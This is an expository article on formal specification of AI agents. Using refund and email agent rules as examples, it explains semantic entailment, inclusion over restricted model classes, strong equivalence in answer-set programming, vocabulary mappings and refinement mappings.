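# Checking whether one formal specification of AI behaviour entails another

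## What it means for one specification to entail another

A formal specification is a mathematically precise statement of which behaviours of a system are acceptable. Engineers have long written such statements for processors, compilers and network protocols. Researchers now also write them for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) gives typical examples: an agent must authenticate a customer before it retrieves that customer's order, a sub-agent may not have any capability that its parent lacks, and spending on tool calls must stay within a budget.

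For two specifications of the same kind of system, the first entails the second if everything that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Checking for entailment is an old exercise in logic, and for simple rules it takes a few lines.

Specialists at a September 2025 seminar found that they did not share a definition of "specification", according to *Specification Engineering* by Chechik, Kang and colleagues. Some meant a description of expected behaviour, such as the contract of a programming interface, while others would count nearly every software artefact, including code. To compare two specifications, it is enough to define a specification narrowly, as a formal statement that sorts behaviours or systems into those that satisfy it and those that do not. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) uses the same idea when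 it defines a specification as a function that returns true or false for each trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions in one run.

### A refund agent and two rules

Take a customer-service agent that can issue refunds, and two rules for it.

- S1: the agent issues a refund only if the amount is at most 50 and the order has passed verification.
- S2: the agent issues a refund only if the amount is at most 100.

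Rules of this kind are in commercial use. *Writing policies in natural language*, part of AWS's documentation on controlling what agents may do, gives an example policy in English and then in Cedar, a formal policy language. The policy allows a user named "refund-agent" to process refunds of less than $500.

Three facts about a customer's request decide whether the agent has kept to S1 and S2: whether it issues a refund, the amount, and whether the order has passed verification. With an arrow for "if … then" and ∧ for "and", the rules become

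S1: refund → (amount ≤ 50 ∧ verified)

S2: refund → amount ≤ 100

An "if … then" formula is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. Both rules are therefore true of any request on which the agent pays nothing.

A model is anything a specification can be true or false of. (A machine-learning model is something else, better called a "network" or "system" here.) The smallest models of the refund rules are assignments of values to the three facts, and five of them are enough to show how the rules differ.

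| Refund issued | Amount | Order verified | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 30 | yes | true | true |
| yes | 80 | yes | false | true |
| yes | 30 | no | false | true |
| yes | 120 | yes | false | false |
| no | 120 | no | true | true |

A model satisfies a specification when the specification is true in that model. The model class of S1 is the set of all models that satisfy S1, written Mod(S1) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory*. The first and last of the five rows belong to Mod(S1), and all but the fourth belong to Mod(S2).

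A model can also be larger than one request. A rule about the order of events, such as authentication before retrieval, is true or false of a whole run. Barke and Murali's collection also includes a bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state, which is true or false only of an entire system, since a single run either reaches the state or does not. The size of the model does not affect the comparison of the refund rules. A run satisfies S1 when every request in it does, and a system satisfies S1 when all its runs do, so if no single request can satisfy S1 and violate S2, no run or system can either.

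### One question in three forms

S1 semantically entails S2 when every model the logic admits that makes S1 true also makes S2 true. A single counterexample, a model that satisfies S1 but violates S2, disproves the entailment. The definition goes back to the logician Alfred Tarski, who proposed in 1936 that a sentence follows from others when no reinterpretation of the non-logical words makes the others true and the sentence false (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). It reached AI through programs that reason. *Using Model Theory to Specify AI Programs* (Frisch, 1985) specifies the input and output of a program that retrieves information from a knowledge base, then proves properties of the program from that specification.

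Entailment is defined over every model, even though only some requests will ever reach the agent. Brachman and Levesque (2005) explain why in their course on knowledge representation. Whoever runs the check has no access to the interpretation the writer intended, but an entailment that holds in all interpretations also holds in the intended one, whichever that is.

In ordinary logic the question of entailment has two other forms, and a tool can use whichever is convenient.

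The first is inclusion. "S1 entails S2" means that any model satisfying S1 satisfies S2. To satisfy S1 is, by definition, to be a member of Mod(S1), and likewise for S2. So the claim is that every member of Mod(S1) is a member of Mod(S2), in symbols Mod(S1) ⊆ Mod(S2). Nothing has happened except a change of notation, provided that both model classes come from all the models the logic admits. (If someone restricts the collection beforehand, for instance to systems that can actually be built, the question changes.)

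In the second form, S1 entails S2 exactly when "S1 and not S2" is unsatisfiable, meaning that no model makes it true. If the entailment fails, some model satisfies S1 but not S2. In ordinary logic a formula is either true or false in a model, so this model also satisfies "not S2", and therefore "S1 and not S2". Conversely, any model of "S1 and not S2" is a counterexample to the entailment.

Computers use this last form because it turns a claim about infinitely many models into a search for a single model. For the refund rules, the search is short enough to do by hand.

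1. "Not S2" is true only where S2 is false, so the agent issues a refund and the amount is above 100.
2. S1 must be true as well. The agent has issued a refund, so the right side of S1 must hold: the amount is at most 50 and the order has passed verification.
3. The amount would have to be at most 50 and above 100. No number is both.

So S1 entails S2, because the table has no row where S1 is true and S2 is false, and no such row could be added. Step 3 relies on arithmetic, so the signs ≤, 50 and 100 must keep their usual meaning in every model. Otherwise, a model in which "50" meant a thousand could break the entailment. Facts like these, which both specifications assume, make up a background theory.

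In the other direction, S2 does not entail S1. A counterexample must satisfy "S2 and not S1", which means a refund of at most 100 for which either the amount is above 50 or the order has not passed verification. A refund of 80 on a verified order is a counterexample because of its amount, and a refund of 30 on an unverified order is one because of the missing verification. Someone who sees only the first may lower the limit in S2 to 50, but the amended S2 still does not entail S1 because it has no condition about verification. The check therefore needs repeating after each repair.

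For real policies, the search uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a formula has a model given theories such as arithmetic.

### Stronger, weaker, and the wrong way round

When S1 entails S2 and S2 does not entail S1, S1 is the stronger specification and S2 is the weaker. *Designing Specifications* (2025), a reading for an MIT programming course, describes the stronger specification as the one whose satisfying implementations form a strict subset of the other's. Ernst's *Comparing procedure specifications* summarises this for students as "stronger = smaller".

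Two specifications can also be incomparable, meaning that neither entails the other. Let S3 require that the order has passed verification, whatever the amount. A verified refund of 500 satisfies S3 but violates S2, and an unverified refund of 30 satisfies S2 but violates S3, so neither specification is stricter than the other.

People easily get the direction wrong, and I think everyday language is part of the reason, since S2 has the bigger number and gives the agent more power.

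 A manager would call it the larger permission. As a specification it is the weaker of the two, because more behaviours satisfy it.

A condition strengthens a rule when added to the right of the arrow and weakens it when added to the left. Suppose a developer moves S1's verification requirement to the left, so that the rule becomes "if the agent issues a refund on a verified order, the amount is at most 50". A refund of 900 on an unverified order satisfies this rule, because the left side is false, so the rule does not even entail S2. Preconditions in programming, which are the requirements a procedure places on its inputs, work the same way. In an example from MIT, one specification for a procedure that finds a value in a list requires the value to occur exactly once, and another requires it to occur at least once. The second requires less of the caller and is stronger, because the procedure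 must also handle lists in which the value occurs more than once.

Negation adds to the difficulty. In an experiment summarised by Chechik and colleagues, Shahar Maoz and Ilia Shevrin gave 181 participants comprehension tasks on a set of 59 Boolean formulas. Removing negation signs and reducing the number of operators were among the changes that helped readers most. The participants read formulas rather than comparing them, so the result bears on entailment only indirectly, but "S1 and not S2" does negate an entire rule.

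A stronger specification is not necessarily better. A rule that forbids all refunds entails both S1 and S2, but an agent that follows it is of no use to a customer. Ernst calls the extreme case, a specification with no precondition and an effect that is always false, "so strong as to be useless".

### Who needs the answer, and in which direction

A team that replaces a policy needs the new one to entail the old one. The team can move from S2 to S1 without disrupting an accounts department that has planned around the cap of 100 in S2. But moving from S1 to S2 could disrupt someone who has relied on the verification in S1.

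With proofs the order is reversed. Suppose engineers have proved that the agent satisfies an older specification. That proof also covers a new specification if the old one entails it. So a proof for S1 also covers S2, but a proof for S2 does not settle whether the agent satisfies S1.

Ambadkar and colleagues use this in reinforcement learning, where a system learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by trial and error. Their program, AutoSpec, starts from a specification too coarse to guide the learning and searches for a refinement, which they define as a specification whose every satisfying trajectory also satisfies the original. A policy that satisfies the refinement with probability 0.9 therefore satisfies the original with probability at least 0.9. In one example, set in a world of nine rooms, the agent must reach an intermediate region that contains an inescapable trap, and the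 refined specification excludes the trap from that region.

A developer who must comply with a regulator's rule needs their own rule to entail it. The regulator's rule need not entail the developer's, but it can be useful to know when it doesn't. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the requirements that only a user named John may process refunds and that refunds are limited to "$500 or less". Its Cedar policy permits John's refunds when the amount is less than 500. If no other policy grants permission, every permitted refund meets the requirements, so the policy entails them. The requirements do not entail the policy, because they allow a refund of exactly $500 and the policy does not. This mismatch does not cause overspending, but it prevents the agent from paying a customer who is owed a $500 refund.

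Such comparisons may matter more as machines take over the writing of proofs. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann sets out the thesis behind a research programme at ARIA, a British public funding agency. In the May 2026 version, Ammann predicts that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". This is presumably because a small, trusted program can check a proof of any length from any source, so nobody has to read the proof. Somebody still has to read the specification, since a valid proof doesn't show that the specification is the right one. Ammann also wants organisations to be able to rely on each other's verified work, as when a regulator accepts a vendor's safety case or one team builds on another's verified component. In both cases, the party receiving the proof may care about a different specification from the one proved, and the proof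 covers that specification too if the proved one entails it. The thesis describes what the programme is betting on, not how far trust has already shifted.

An entailment check compares two specifications but does not show that any system meets either of them. This distinction can blur in formalisms that express both questions in the same way. Lamport's *The Temporal Logic of Actions* describes systems and their properties in one logic, so "this system meets its specification" and "this system implements that one" both become logical implications. But S1 entails S2 even if the deployed agent pays out 400 on unverified orders every afternoon. To conclude from the entailment that the agent meets S2, one needs separate evidence that it meets S1, such as a proof about the software or a gate that blocks every refund outside the rule.

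The check also doesn't reveal what both specifications leave out. Barke and Murali describe an email agent under a rule about reading messages and replying to them. If the agent reads a message, leaks a password and then sends the reply, it still satisfies the rule, because the rule's vocabulary has no term for the leak. Similarly, neither S1 nor S2 mentions the account that receives the money, so an agent that sends every refund to a stranger can satisfy both.

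## Semantic entailment compared with inclusion between classes of systems

Entailment and model-class inclusion coincide over all the models the logic admits, but few practical checks cover all of them. A company may care only about agents that run on its own payment tool, and a solver may check only refunds up to some limit. Under such restrictions, entailment and inclusion can differ.

Let K be any collection of models, and write Mod_K(S) for the models in K that satisfy S:

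Mod_K(S) = Mod(S) ∩ K

Model-class inclusion in K holds when Mod_K(S1) ⊆ Mod_K(S2), meaning that every model in K that satisfies S1 also satisfies S2. Models outside K do not affect whether it holds.

If S1 entails S2, then Mod_K(S1) is included in Mod_K(S2) for every collection K. Any model M in Mod_K(S1) satisfies S1, so by the entailment it also satisfies S2. Since M belongs to K, it is in Mod_K(S2). The proof does not depend on which models K contains, so it holds for every K.

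The converse holds only if K contains a counterexample whenever one exists. Inclusion in K fails exactly when K contains a counterexample, so if S1 does not entail S2 but every counterexample lies outside K, inclusion in K still holds. Some small collections meet this condition. The refund rules of the previous section compare the amount only with 50 and 100, so a collection that covers the amounts 30, 80 and 120, each with and without a refund and with and without verification, contains a counterexample whenever any amount would give one.

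### A case with sixteen models

The rules were S1, "refund only if the amount is at most 50 and the order has passed verification", and S2, "refund only if the amount is at most 100". S2 does not entail S1. Now suppose the agent pays in vouchers worth 25, 50, 80 or 150. A model specifies which voucher the customer asked for, whether the order has passed verification, and whether the agent issued the voucher, so there are 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 models. The eight in which the agent issues nothing satisfy both rules. The other eight divide as follows.

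| Voucher issued | Verified order | Unverified order |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | satisfies both | satisfies S2 only |
| 50 | satisfies both | satisfies S2 only |
| 80 | satisfies S2 only | satisfies S2 only |
| 150 | satisfies neither | satisfies neither |

Four models are counterexamples to the claim that S2 entails S1. If the payment tool rejects every unverified order, this rules out the right-hand column and leaves twelve models. One counterexample remains, the voucher of 80 on a verified order, so inclusion still fails.

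When the shop withdraws the 80 voucher, nine models remain and none is a counterexample. Eight satisfy both rules, and the ninth, a voucher of 150 on a verified order, violates both. Within this collection S1 and S2 have the same model class, so the weaker rule excludes every model that the stronger one excludes, although the wording of both rules is unchanged. Reintroducing the 80 voucher would restore the counterexample.

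### Which answers carry over

Suppose that K is part of a larger collection L. Any counterexample in K is also in L, so if inclusion holds in L, it holds in K. But inclusion can hold in K and fail in L. In the voucher case, it held for the nine models but failed for the twelve.

The checked class is the collection of models over which a tool runs the check, and the real class is the collection of models that can occur where the specification is used. The carry-over rule determines when the tool's result can be trusted.

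| Checked class and real class | A "yes" from the tool | A "no" from the tool |
|---|---|---|
| They are the same | sound | sound |
| The checked class contains more | sound | the counterexample may be one that cannot occur |
| The checked class contains less | a real counterexample may lie outside the check | sound |
| Each contains models the other lacks | may be wrong | may be wrong |

A "yes" is sound if the checked class contains the real class, and a "no" is sound if the real class contains the checked class. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since a tool can be right by luck. A "no" usually comes with a particular model, and somebody who knows the system can ask whether that model could ever occur. Trusting a "yes" requires knowing something about the whole class, because it comes with no model to examine.

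Semantic entailment is the case in which the class of systems checked contains every model the logic admits. A positive result therefore holds for the voucher tool, for next year's tool and for a bank transfer system that nobody has designed yet, provided the logic admits models of those systems. This condition can fail. For example, a logic in which an agent either issues a refund or does not has no model of a payment that stalls partway.

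That reach has a price. A compliance officer who insists on entailment will reject S2 as a replacement for S1 in the shop with nine models, where the replacement could do no harm. Inclusion in K captures implications of this kind, which hold only for the systems one can build or is prepared to allow. (Open implication, which concerns systems that meet S1 whatever their environment does, is another inclusion between classes of systems.)

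### When the class is a class of programs

Coding agents are a current example where entailment depends heavily on K. *Skeleton Coding* (Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who gives an agent a set of tests and hopes that any program that passes them is acceptable. The tests are a specification, and the user hopes that it implies their real one. Over all possible programs, a finite set of tests rarely implies much, because a program can pass them and return nonsense on other inputs. But an agent first chooses a structure, meaning a division into data types, modules and functions, and then looks only for a program with that structure.

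One of their theorems shows how much the answer can depend on the structure. For any number d, they construct a target function and two structures for it, each of which allows 2^d programs with different behaviour. Under the first structure, each test eliminates half of the wrong programs, so d tests are enough. Under the second, each test eliminates at most one program, so the user needs 2^d − 1 tests. With d = 10, each structure allows 1,024 programs, and the user needs 10 tests under the first but 1,023 under the second. If the user prepares the ten tests and the agent picks the second structure, at least 1,014 programs still pass, only one of which is right. The user's "yes" was sound for the programs allowed by the first structure, but not for those allowed by the second.

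The two structures are built to make the theorem true, so the numbers are no guide to ordinary software. In experiments closer to practice, Golatkar and colleagues report that structural specifications raised the mean pass rate from 72% to 89% on the SCBench benchmark and from 29.0% to 74.2% on SDDBench. The best specifications of behaviour alone added at most 9.4 percentage points. A pass rate does not establish an implication, but the gain is what one would expect if tests provide more information about a program whose structure is already known.

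They propose that the user fix the structure in a code-like outline, which they call a skeleton. Another of their theorems expresses this as an inclusion, for a user who has a local specification for each component. The user needs no further tests of the whole program exactly when every program that has the skeleton, and whose components all meet their local specifications, is acceptable. In the notation used here, K is the set of programs with that skeleton, and the components' specifications together must imply acceptability inside K. The same specifications might imply nothing useful about a program that connects its parts differently.

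However, fixing K formally does not guarantee that it holds in practice. Golatkar and colleagues themselves point out that prompting a language model is not the same as conditioning a probability distribution on a fact, so an agent given a skeleton may depart from it. The inclusion therefore applies only if a person or tool confirms that the finished code has the structure the proof assumed.

### Consequences, model classes and intended models

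Software theorists usually start from classes of models. In *Building Specifications in the Event-B Institution*, Farrell, Monahan and Power (2022) give a precise meaning to the specification language Event-B. They follow Donald Sannella and Andrzej Tarlecki, who define the meaning of a specification SP as its vocabulary together with its class of models, written Mod[SP]. If two specifications SP and SP′ use the same vocabulary, then SP′ refines SP when Mod[SP′] ⊆ Mod[SP].

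Refinement in this sense is a method of developing programs as well as a relation. Rodrigues, Martins and colleagues (2011), in *Refinement by interpretation in π-institutions*, describe it as a chain of specifications, each more detailed than the last, which continues until the class of models is narrow enough to make a program easy to produce. Since inclusion is transitive, the final program satisfies the first specification.

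In their own theory, Rodrigues and colleagues instead define the meaning of a specification as everything that follows from it, and they require a refinement to preserve those consequences. If both specifications are lists of sentences, and "follows from" means "is true in every model of", this requirement is equivalent to inclusion. Every model of the new list satisfies the old list exactly when each sentence of the old list follows from the new one.

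The two definitions can give different answers when no sentence of the language is true of exactly the systems in K. Suppose that K contains only agents that cost less than a certain sum to run, and that the language has no word for cost. The sentences true of every cheap agent that satisfies S may then be exactly those true of every agent that satisfies S. Comparing the two classes by their consequences would show no difference, although the larger class is not included in the smaller. Detecting the difference in cost requires comparing the classes directly or extending the language to express cost.

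A draft framework from W3C, the standards body for the web, defines entailment in terms of "intended models". A set of rules R entails a formula when the formula is true in every intended model of R. The designers of each rule language choose which models count as intended. If they include every model, the result is classical entailment. They may instead include only the minimal models, in which no fact is true unnecessarily, or a still narrower selection. The framework cites work by Shoham in 1987 as the source of this idea.

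Its example is a single rule, "p if not q". In classical logic this is equivalent to "p or q", which is true when either p or q is true. In most rule-based systems, "not q" means "there is no way to establish q". Nothing in the rule establishes q, so p follows, and the only intended model is the one in which p is true and q is false.

There is an important difference between this K and the collection of vouchers. The intended models belong to a particular set of rules, so when the rules change, K changes too. Fandinno and Lifschitz (2025), in *Deductive Systems for Logic Programs with Counting*, give a pair of one-rule programs that brings this out:

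p ← not q

q ← not p

The arrow now points from the condition to the conclusion, as is usual in logic programming. The rules have the same truth table when read as classical formulas, but they have different intended models when read as programs. Only p is true in the first model, and only q is true in the second.

Under W3C's definition, the first rule entails the second because the second, read as a formula, is true whenever p is true. But the intended model of the first rule is not an intended model of the second. Entailment always implies inclusion when K is fixed, but here even that implication fails because each program has its own K.

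### Permissions with exceptions

Fixing K also ensures that adding the same requirement to both specifications preserves inclusion. If Mod_K(S1) ⊆ Mod_K(S2), then any model in K that satisfies S1 and a new requirement R also satisfies S2 and R. A team can therefore compare two versions of one clause without reading the rest of the document.

Rules with defaults do not have this property. A default is a conclusion that stands until some exception defeats it, and people write permissions in this form all the time. Take two rules for an email agent:

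- A: the agent may send a message unless the message is flagged.
- B: the agent may send a message.

As logic programs they are

A: send ← not flagged

B: send

The intended models here are answer sets, also called stable models. *On Solution Correspondences in Answer-Set Programming*, by Eiter, Tompits and Woltran, restates the standard definition, due to Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz. To test whether a set of facts is an answer set, one deletes every rule with a condition "not x" where x is in the set, then deletes the remaining "not" conditions from the other rules. The set is an answer set if it is a minimal set of facts that satisfies the rules left over.

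For A, the guess {send} passes. It does not contain "flagged", so the rule loses its condition and becomes the plain fact "send". The smallest set that satisfies this fact is {send}, which matches the guess. No other guess passes. With the guess {flagged}, for instance, the rule disappears and the smallest set is empty. Rule B also has {send} as its only answer set, so A and B currently agree.

Adding the fact "flagged" to both programs, whose answer sets were identical, leaves them with none in common, so inclusion fails in both directions. For A, the guess {flagged} deletes the sending rule and leaves the fact "flagged", which confirms the guess. This is the only answer set, so the agent may not send. For B, the only answer set is {send, flagged}, so the agent may send. The earlier proof breaks because the addition removes intended models but also creates one, {flagged}, which was not an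 answer set of A.

In practice flags arrive after the policy is in force, often from another team or an automatic filter. A reviewer who compares the two policies on an ordinary day, finds the same permissions and replaces A with B has removed a safeguard that was not yet doing anything. (Policy languages with separate permit and forbid rules can have the same weakness, since a later "forbid" may cancel an earlier "permit".)

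### Strong equivalence

Strong equivalence solves this problem by including the additions in its definition. Two programs P and Q are strongly equivalent if, for every program R, P together with R has the same answer sets as Q together with R. Lifschitz, David Pearce and Agustín Valverde introduced the notion in 2001. A and B are not strongly equivalent, because adding R = {flagged} to each gives different answer sets.

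Nobody can try every R, so the definition would be of little use without a test. Lifschitz, Pearce and Valverde supplied one by showing that two programs are strongly equivalent exactly when they are equivalent in a logic called here-and-there. A model in this logic is a pair (X, Y) of sets of facts, with X contained in Y. Y is a guess at the final answer, and X is a candidate for what the rules establish given that guess. The pair satisfies a program when Y satisfies the original rules and X satisfies the rules that remain after the deletions for Y.

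A set Y is then an answer set when (Y, Y) satisfies the program and no pair (X, Y) with a smaller X does. Rule B has three such pairs, because "send" must appear in both halves:

- ({send}, {send})
- ({send}, {send, flagged})
- ({send, flagged}, {send, flagged})

Rule A has the same three pairs and four more. One of the extra pairs is (∅, {flagged}), where ∅ is the empty set. A guess that contains "flagged" switches the rule off, so nothing is left to establish. This pair describes how A would behave if a flag were added, although A's answer set contains no flag.

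The argument for a fixed K also works when the models are pairs. A pair satisfies P together with R exactly when it satisfies P and satisfies R. So if P and Q have the same pairs, they still have the same pairs after any R is added to both, and therefore the same answer sets, because the pairs determine the answer sets. If P and Q have different pairs, some addition gives them different answer sets, and Eiter and colleagues cite a result that this addition needs only plain facts and rules of the form "a if b".

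The original theorem covered propositional programs, which have no variables. Researchers are still extending it to richer languages. Fandinno and Lifschitz extend the method to programs with counting, and *Strong Equivalence in Answer Set Programming with Constraints* (2025) treats programs with constraints. *Equilibrium Semantics and Strong Equivalence for Higher-Order Logic Programs* (2026) proves both directions of the result for programs whose predicates can apply to other predicates.

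Most questions about specifications run in one direction only, though. *Characterization of Logic Program Revision as an Extension of Propositional Revision* (2015) defines a one-way relation, under which P stands below Q when all of P's pairs are pairs of Q. B stands below A by this definition, but an answer set of B may not remain an answer set of A after an addition to both, because having more pairs can mean having fewer answer sets. When the flag is added, B has the answer set {send, flagged} and A does not. One of A's extra pairs, ({flagged}, {send, flagged}), eliminates that answer set because it shows that "flagged" alone is enough for that guess.

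Eiter and colleagues give a condition for the one-way question. When any rules at all may be added, it reduces to two requirements. Every answer set of P with R is also an answer set of Q with R, for all R, exactly when the following hold for each Y such that (Y, Y) satisfies P:

1. (Y, Y) also satisfies Q.
2. Every pair (X, Y) that satisfies Q also satisfies P.

The first inclusion runs from P to Q and the second from Q to P.

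### Which additions to allow

Strong equivalence can be too strict, since some additions will never happen. Eiter and colleagues treat the permitted additions as a parameter. Allowing no additions gives ordinary equivalence, allowing facts but no rules gives uniform equivalence, and allowing anything gives strong equivalence. As with models, programs that agree under a range of additions also agree under any narrower range within it, and an addition that separates them still does so when the range is widened.

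One of their examples has two programs over four facts, a, b, c and d. Neither program has any answer set, so they are equivalent in the ordinary sense. Adding the fact a gives the first program two answer sets, {a, b, c} and {a, b, d}, but gives the second only {a, b, c}. The programs are interchangeable as long as the added rules mention neither a nor b. Similarly, replacing A with B is safe if no later rule can mention "flagged". Whether that condition holds depends on the organisation that maintains the policy, so no solver can check it.

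Comparing only part of each answer set, such as the permissions without the auxiliary facts, makes the problem harder. Eiter and colleagues prove that in some cases the smallest addition that breaks inclusion is exponentially larger than the two programs. Testing a few plausible additions by hand may therefore miss a difference.

Tools exist for the restricted question. Potassco's *Specification (.spec)*, a documentation page for a logic-program verifier, explains how to compare a program with a specification under stated assumptions about the inputs. For a graph-colouring program, the assumption is that edges join only vertices. The tool proves the two directions separately, so a user can verify that the program meets the specification without showing that the specification describes the program completely.

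### A proof over the wrong class

Strong equivalence also supplies a case in which researchers chose the wrong K and the carry-over rule explains why no harm came of it. Jan Heuer, in a bachelor's thesis at the University of Potsdam, built a program that tests strong equivalence with an ordinary theorem prover. It gives every fact a second copy, marked with a prime, so that "send" belongs to the established part X and "send′" to the guess Y. Since X lies inside Y, each fact implies its copy. Rule A becomes

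(¬flagged′ → send) ∧ (¬flagged′ → send′)

where ¬ means "not", and rule B becomes plain "send". The two formulas differ when flagged′ is true and send is false, so classical logic now detects the difference that the answer sets concealed.

Fandinno and Lifschitz show in *On Heuer's Procedure for Verifying Strong Equivalence* that Heuer's justification for the method was incorrect. The justification required the translated programs to agree under all interpretations, including those that give arithmetic symbols an unusual meaning. The facts p(2 + 3) and p(5) are strongly equivalent, but one can be true and the other false under an interpretation where 2 + 3 is not 5. The corrected theorem uses only standard interpretations, in which numbers and operations have their usual meaning.

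The program itself needed no repair. It looks for a proof from axioms that hold in every standard interpretation. The class it checks, all models of those axioms, therefore contains the class of standard interpretations, so a proof establishes that the programs being compared are strongly equivalent. If the prover finds no proof, they may still be strongly equivalent, because they may differ only in interpretations where 2 + 3 is not 5.

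## Putting both specifications into one formal language

A solver could compare S1 and S2 directly because both rules use the words "refund" and "amount". Specifications by different authors rarely share vocabulary this closely. An accounts department writes about refunds, while the engineers who maintain the payment tool write about its commands. A solver treats these different names as unrelated.

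Suppose the tool has two commands that return money. The command issue_credit adds to the customer's balance with the shop, and reverse_charge sends money back to the customer's card. The engineers' specification is

D: (issue_credit → amount ≤ 50) ∧ (reverse_charge → verified)

Credits have a cap of 50. Reversals need a verified order but have no cap. The accounts department wants to know whether D entails S2, which is "refund → amount ≤ 100".

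A solver given these two formulas unchanged returns "no", with a counterexample such as a refund of 500 for which the agent used neither command. Such a refund cannot occur, but the solver can make "refund" true in any model because the word does not appear in D. It would return "no" even if D banned both commands outright.

The check lacks a vocabulary mapping, which defines the words of one specification in the words of the other. Here the mapping is

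refund ↔ (issue_credit ∨ reverse_charge)

where ∨ means "or" and ↔ means "exactly when". Replacing "refund" in S2 by its definition gives

(issue_credit ∨ reverse_charge) → amount ≤ 100

A counterexample needs an amount above 100 and at least one of the two commands. D caps credits at 50, so the command must be reverse_charge, for example a reversal of 900 on a verified order. The answer is still "no", but this time the counterexample is a payment the agent could make, and the engineers can prevent it by capping reversals at 100.

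### When the mapping is wrong

Suppose the person who prepares the check finds issue_credit in the tool's manual, assumes it is the refund command and overlooks reverse_charge. S2 becomes "issue_credit → amount ≤ 100". D entails this formula, since a credit of at most 50 is also at most 100, so the solver returns "yes". The proof is valid and anyone can check it, but the agent can still use reverse_charge to send 900 back to a customer's card.

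This mapping was too narrow, and it produced a false "yes" because "refund" is to the left of the arrow in S2, where narrowing a condition weakens the rule. To the right of the arrow, a mapping that is too wide can produce a false "yes". For example, under the rule "if the shop upholds a complaint, the agent issues a refund", an agent that only ever apologises will pass if the mapping counts a written apology as a refund.

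Quantities need the same care as actions. Suppose the engineers cap credits at 50 and reversals at 80, and the agent may use both commands on one order. If the mapping defines "amount" as the larger of the two payments, S2 follows. If it defines "amount" as their sum, a customer can receive 130 and S2 fails. Someone has to ask the accounts department whether its limit of 100 applies to each payment or to each order.

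### Forgetting the extra symbols

A model of D records which command the agent used and whether the order was verified. A model of S2 needs to record only whether there was a refund and for how much. Taken literally, the inclusion Mod(D) ⊆ Mod(S2) therefore compares objects of different kinds.

The remedy is to cut each model of D down to its reduct, the part that the vocabulary of S2 can describe. *Proof Scores* (Riesco, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a survey of a verification method, gives the standard definition. A mapping χ sends each symbol of the smaller vocabulary to a symbol of the larger one. The reduct interprets each small-vocabulary symbol x as the original model interprets χ(x), and drops everything else. In one of the survey's examples, the original model consists of lists of natural numbers, with operations for joining lists and taking them apart. Its reduct to the vocabulary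 of arithmetic is the natural numbers with addition.

Their mappings send each symbol to a single symbol, so "refund" cannot be mapped directly to "issue_credit or reverse_charge". The solution is to add a new symbol, say money_back, to the tool's vocabulary, define it by "money_back ↔ (issue_credit ∨ reverse_charge)", and map "refund" to it. The definition fixes the value of money_back in every model, so adding it does not exclude any model of D.

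The table gives four models of the payment tool, all with verified orders, and their reducts under the right mapping and the wrong one.

| What the agent did | D | Reduct if "refund" means either command | S2 | Reduct if "refund" means issue_credit only | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| credit of 30 | true | refund of 30 | true | refund of 30 | true |
| reversal of 60 | true | refund of 60 | true | no refund | true |
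| reversal of 900 | true | refund of 900 | false | no refund | true |
| credit of 900 | false | refund of 900 | false | refund of 900 | false |

The third row is the counterexample. Under the wrong mapping its reduct contains no refund, so S2 is true of it.

There are now two ways to run the check. One can translate S2 into the tool's vocabulary and test it on the full models of D, as in the worked example, or leave S2 alone and test it on the reducts. A result known as the satisfaction condition guarantees that the two agree. In Riesco and colleagues' notation, for every model A′ of the larger vocabulary and every sentence γ of the smaller one,

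A′ ⊨ χ(γ) if and only if A′↾χ ⊨ γ

where ⊨ means "satisfies", χ(γ) is the translated sentence and A′↾χ is the reduct. Solvers work with formulas, so in practice people translate the sentence. The reducts are still worth thinking about, because they reveal how much of a detailed specification survives the change of vocabulary. In this case nothing does. A verified reversal can have any amount, so every combination of "refund" and "amount" is the reduct of some model of D. For a reader who knows only those two words, D is no restriction at all.

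### Hidden state and refinement mappings

In the refund example, the surplus symbols belong to D, the specification that is supposed to entail the other, but the other specification can have surplus symbols too. Suppose it is a finance rule that sets a budget: a counter b starts at 100, the agent may refund an amount a only if a ≤ b, and each refund lowers b by a. The agent doesn't have to store b. The counter is hidden state that helps describe which sequences of payments are acceptable, and a sequence satisfies the rule if some series of values for b fits it.

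Hidden state makes the comparison harder. Showing that a run of the first specification satisfies the second requires supplying the hidden values, and showing that it doesn't requires ruling out every possible sequence of them.

A refinement mapping computes the values from the current state of the first specification. Suppose the agent's own specification keeps a running total, *spent*, which starts at 0, and allows a refund of amount *a* only if *spent* + *a* ≤ 80. The mapping is *b* = 100 − *spent*, and it needs two checks.

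1. At the start, spent is 0, so b is 100, as the finance rule requires.
2. When the agent refunds a, the amount is at most 80 − spent, which is less than 100 − spent, so a ≤ b. The refund raises spent by a and therefore lowers b by a, again as the rule requires.

The starting state matches and every step preserves the match, so runs of any length satisfy the finance rule. Nobody has to examine a whole run. (If the specifications also demand that something eventually happens, that part needs a separate argument.)

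A refinement mapping proves inclusion, but inclusion can hold when no refinement mapping exists. Suppose that under the second specification, the system secretly chooses a payment method, credit or reversal, at the start of a conversation and uses it once the customer asks for money. Under the first specification, the system chooses only after the customer has asked. Both specifications allow the same observable runs, in which a request is followed by either a credit or a reversal. But a refinement mapping must pair the first specification's opening state, which is the same in both runs, with a state of the second in which the choice has already been made. Whichever method was chosen in that state, the run that ends in the other method has no match.

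The same thing happens when the second specification has a variable that the first lacks, such as the number of refunds so far. The first specification may be in the same state after one refund and after two, and then no function of that state can give the correct count in both cases.

Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport solved both problems in 1991 by adding variables to the first specification without changing its visible runs. A history variable records what has already happened. A prophecy variable holds a guess about what will happen. In the payment example, it would contain the coming choice from the start, so the mapping could read the secret choice from it. They proved that, under certain conditions, if the inclusion holds, adding suitable history and prophecy variables guarantees that a mapping exists. One condition is that any finite stretch of visible behaviour leaves only finitely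 many possibilities for the second specification's hidden state. Failing to find a mapping therefore does not refute the inclusion, because the first specification may just need another variable.

### Starting from prose

Many specifications begin as ordinary text. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents on how their language models should behave. To compare two such texts with a solver, someone must first translate each into a formula. The solver compares only the formulas, so its answer applies to the texts only if the formulas accurately capture what the texts mean.

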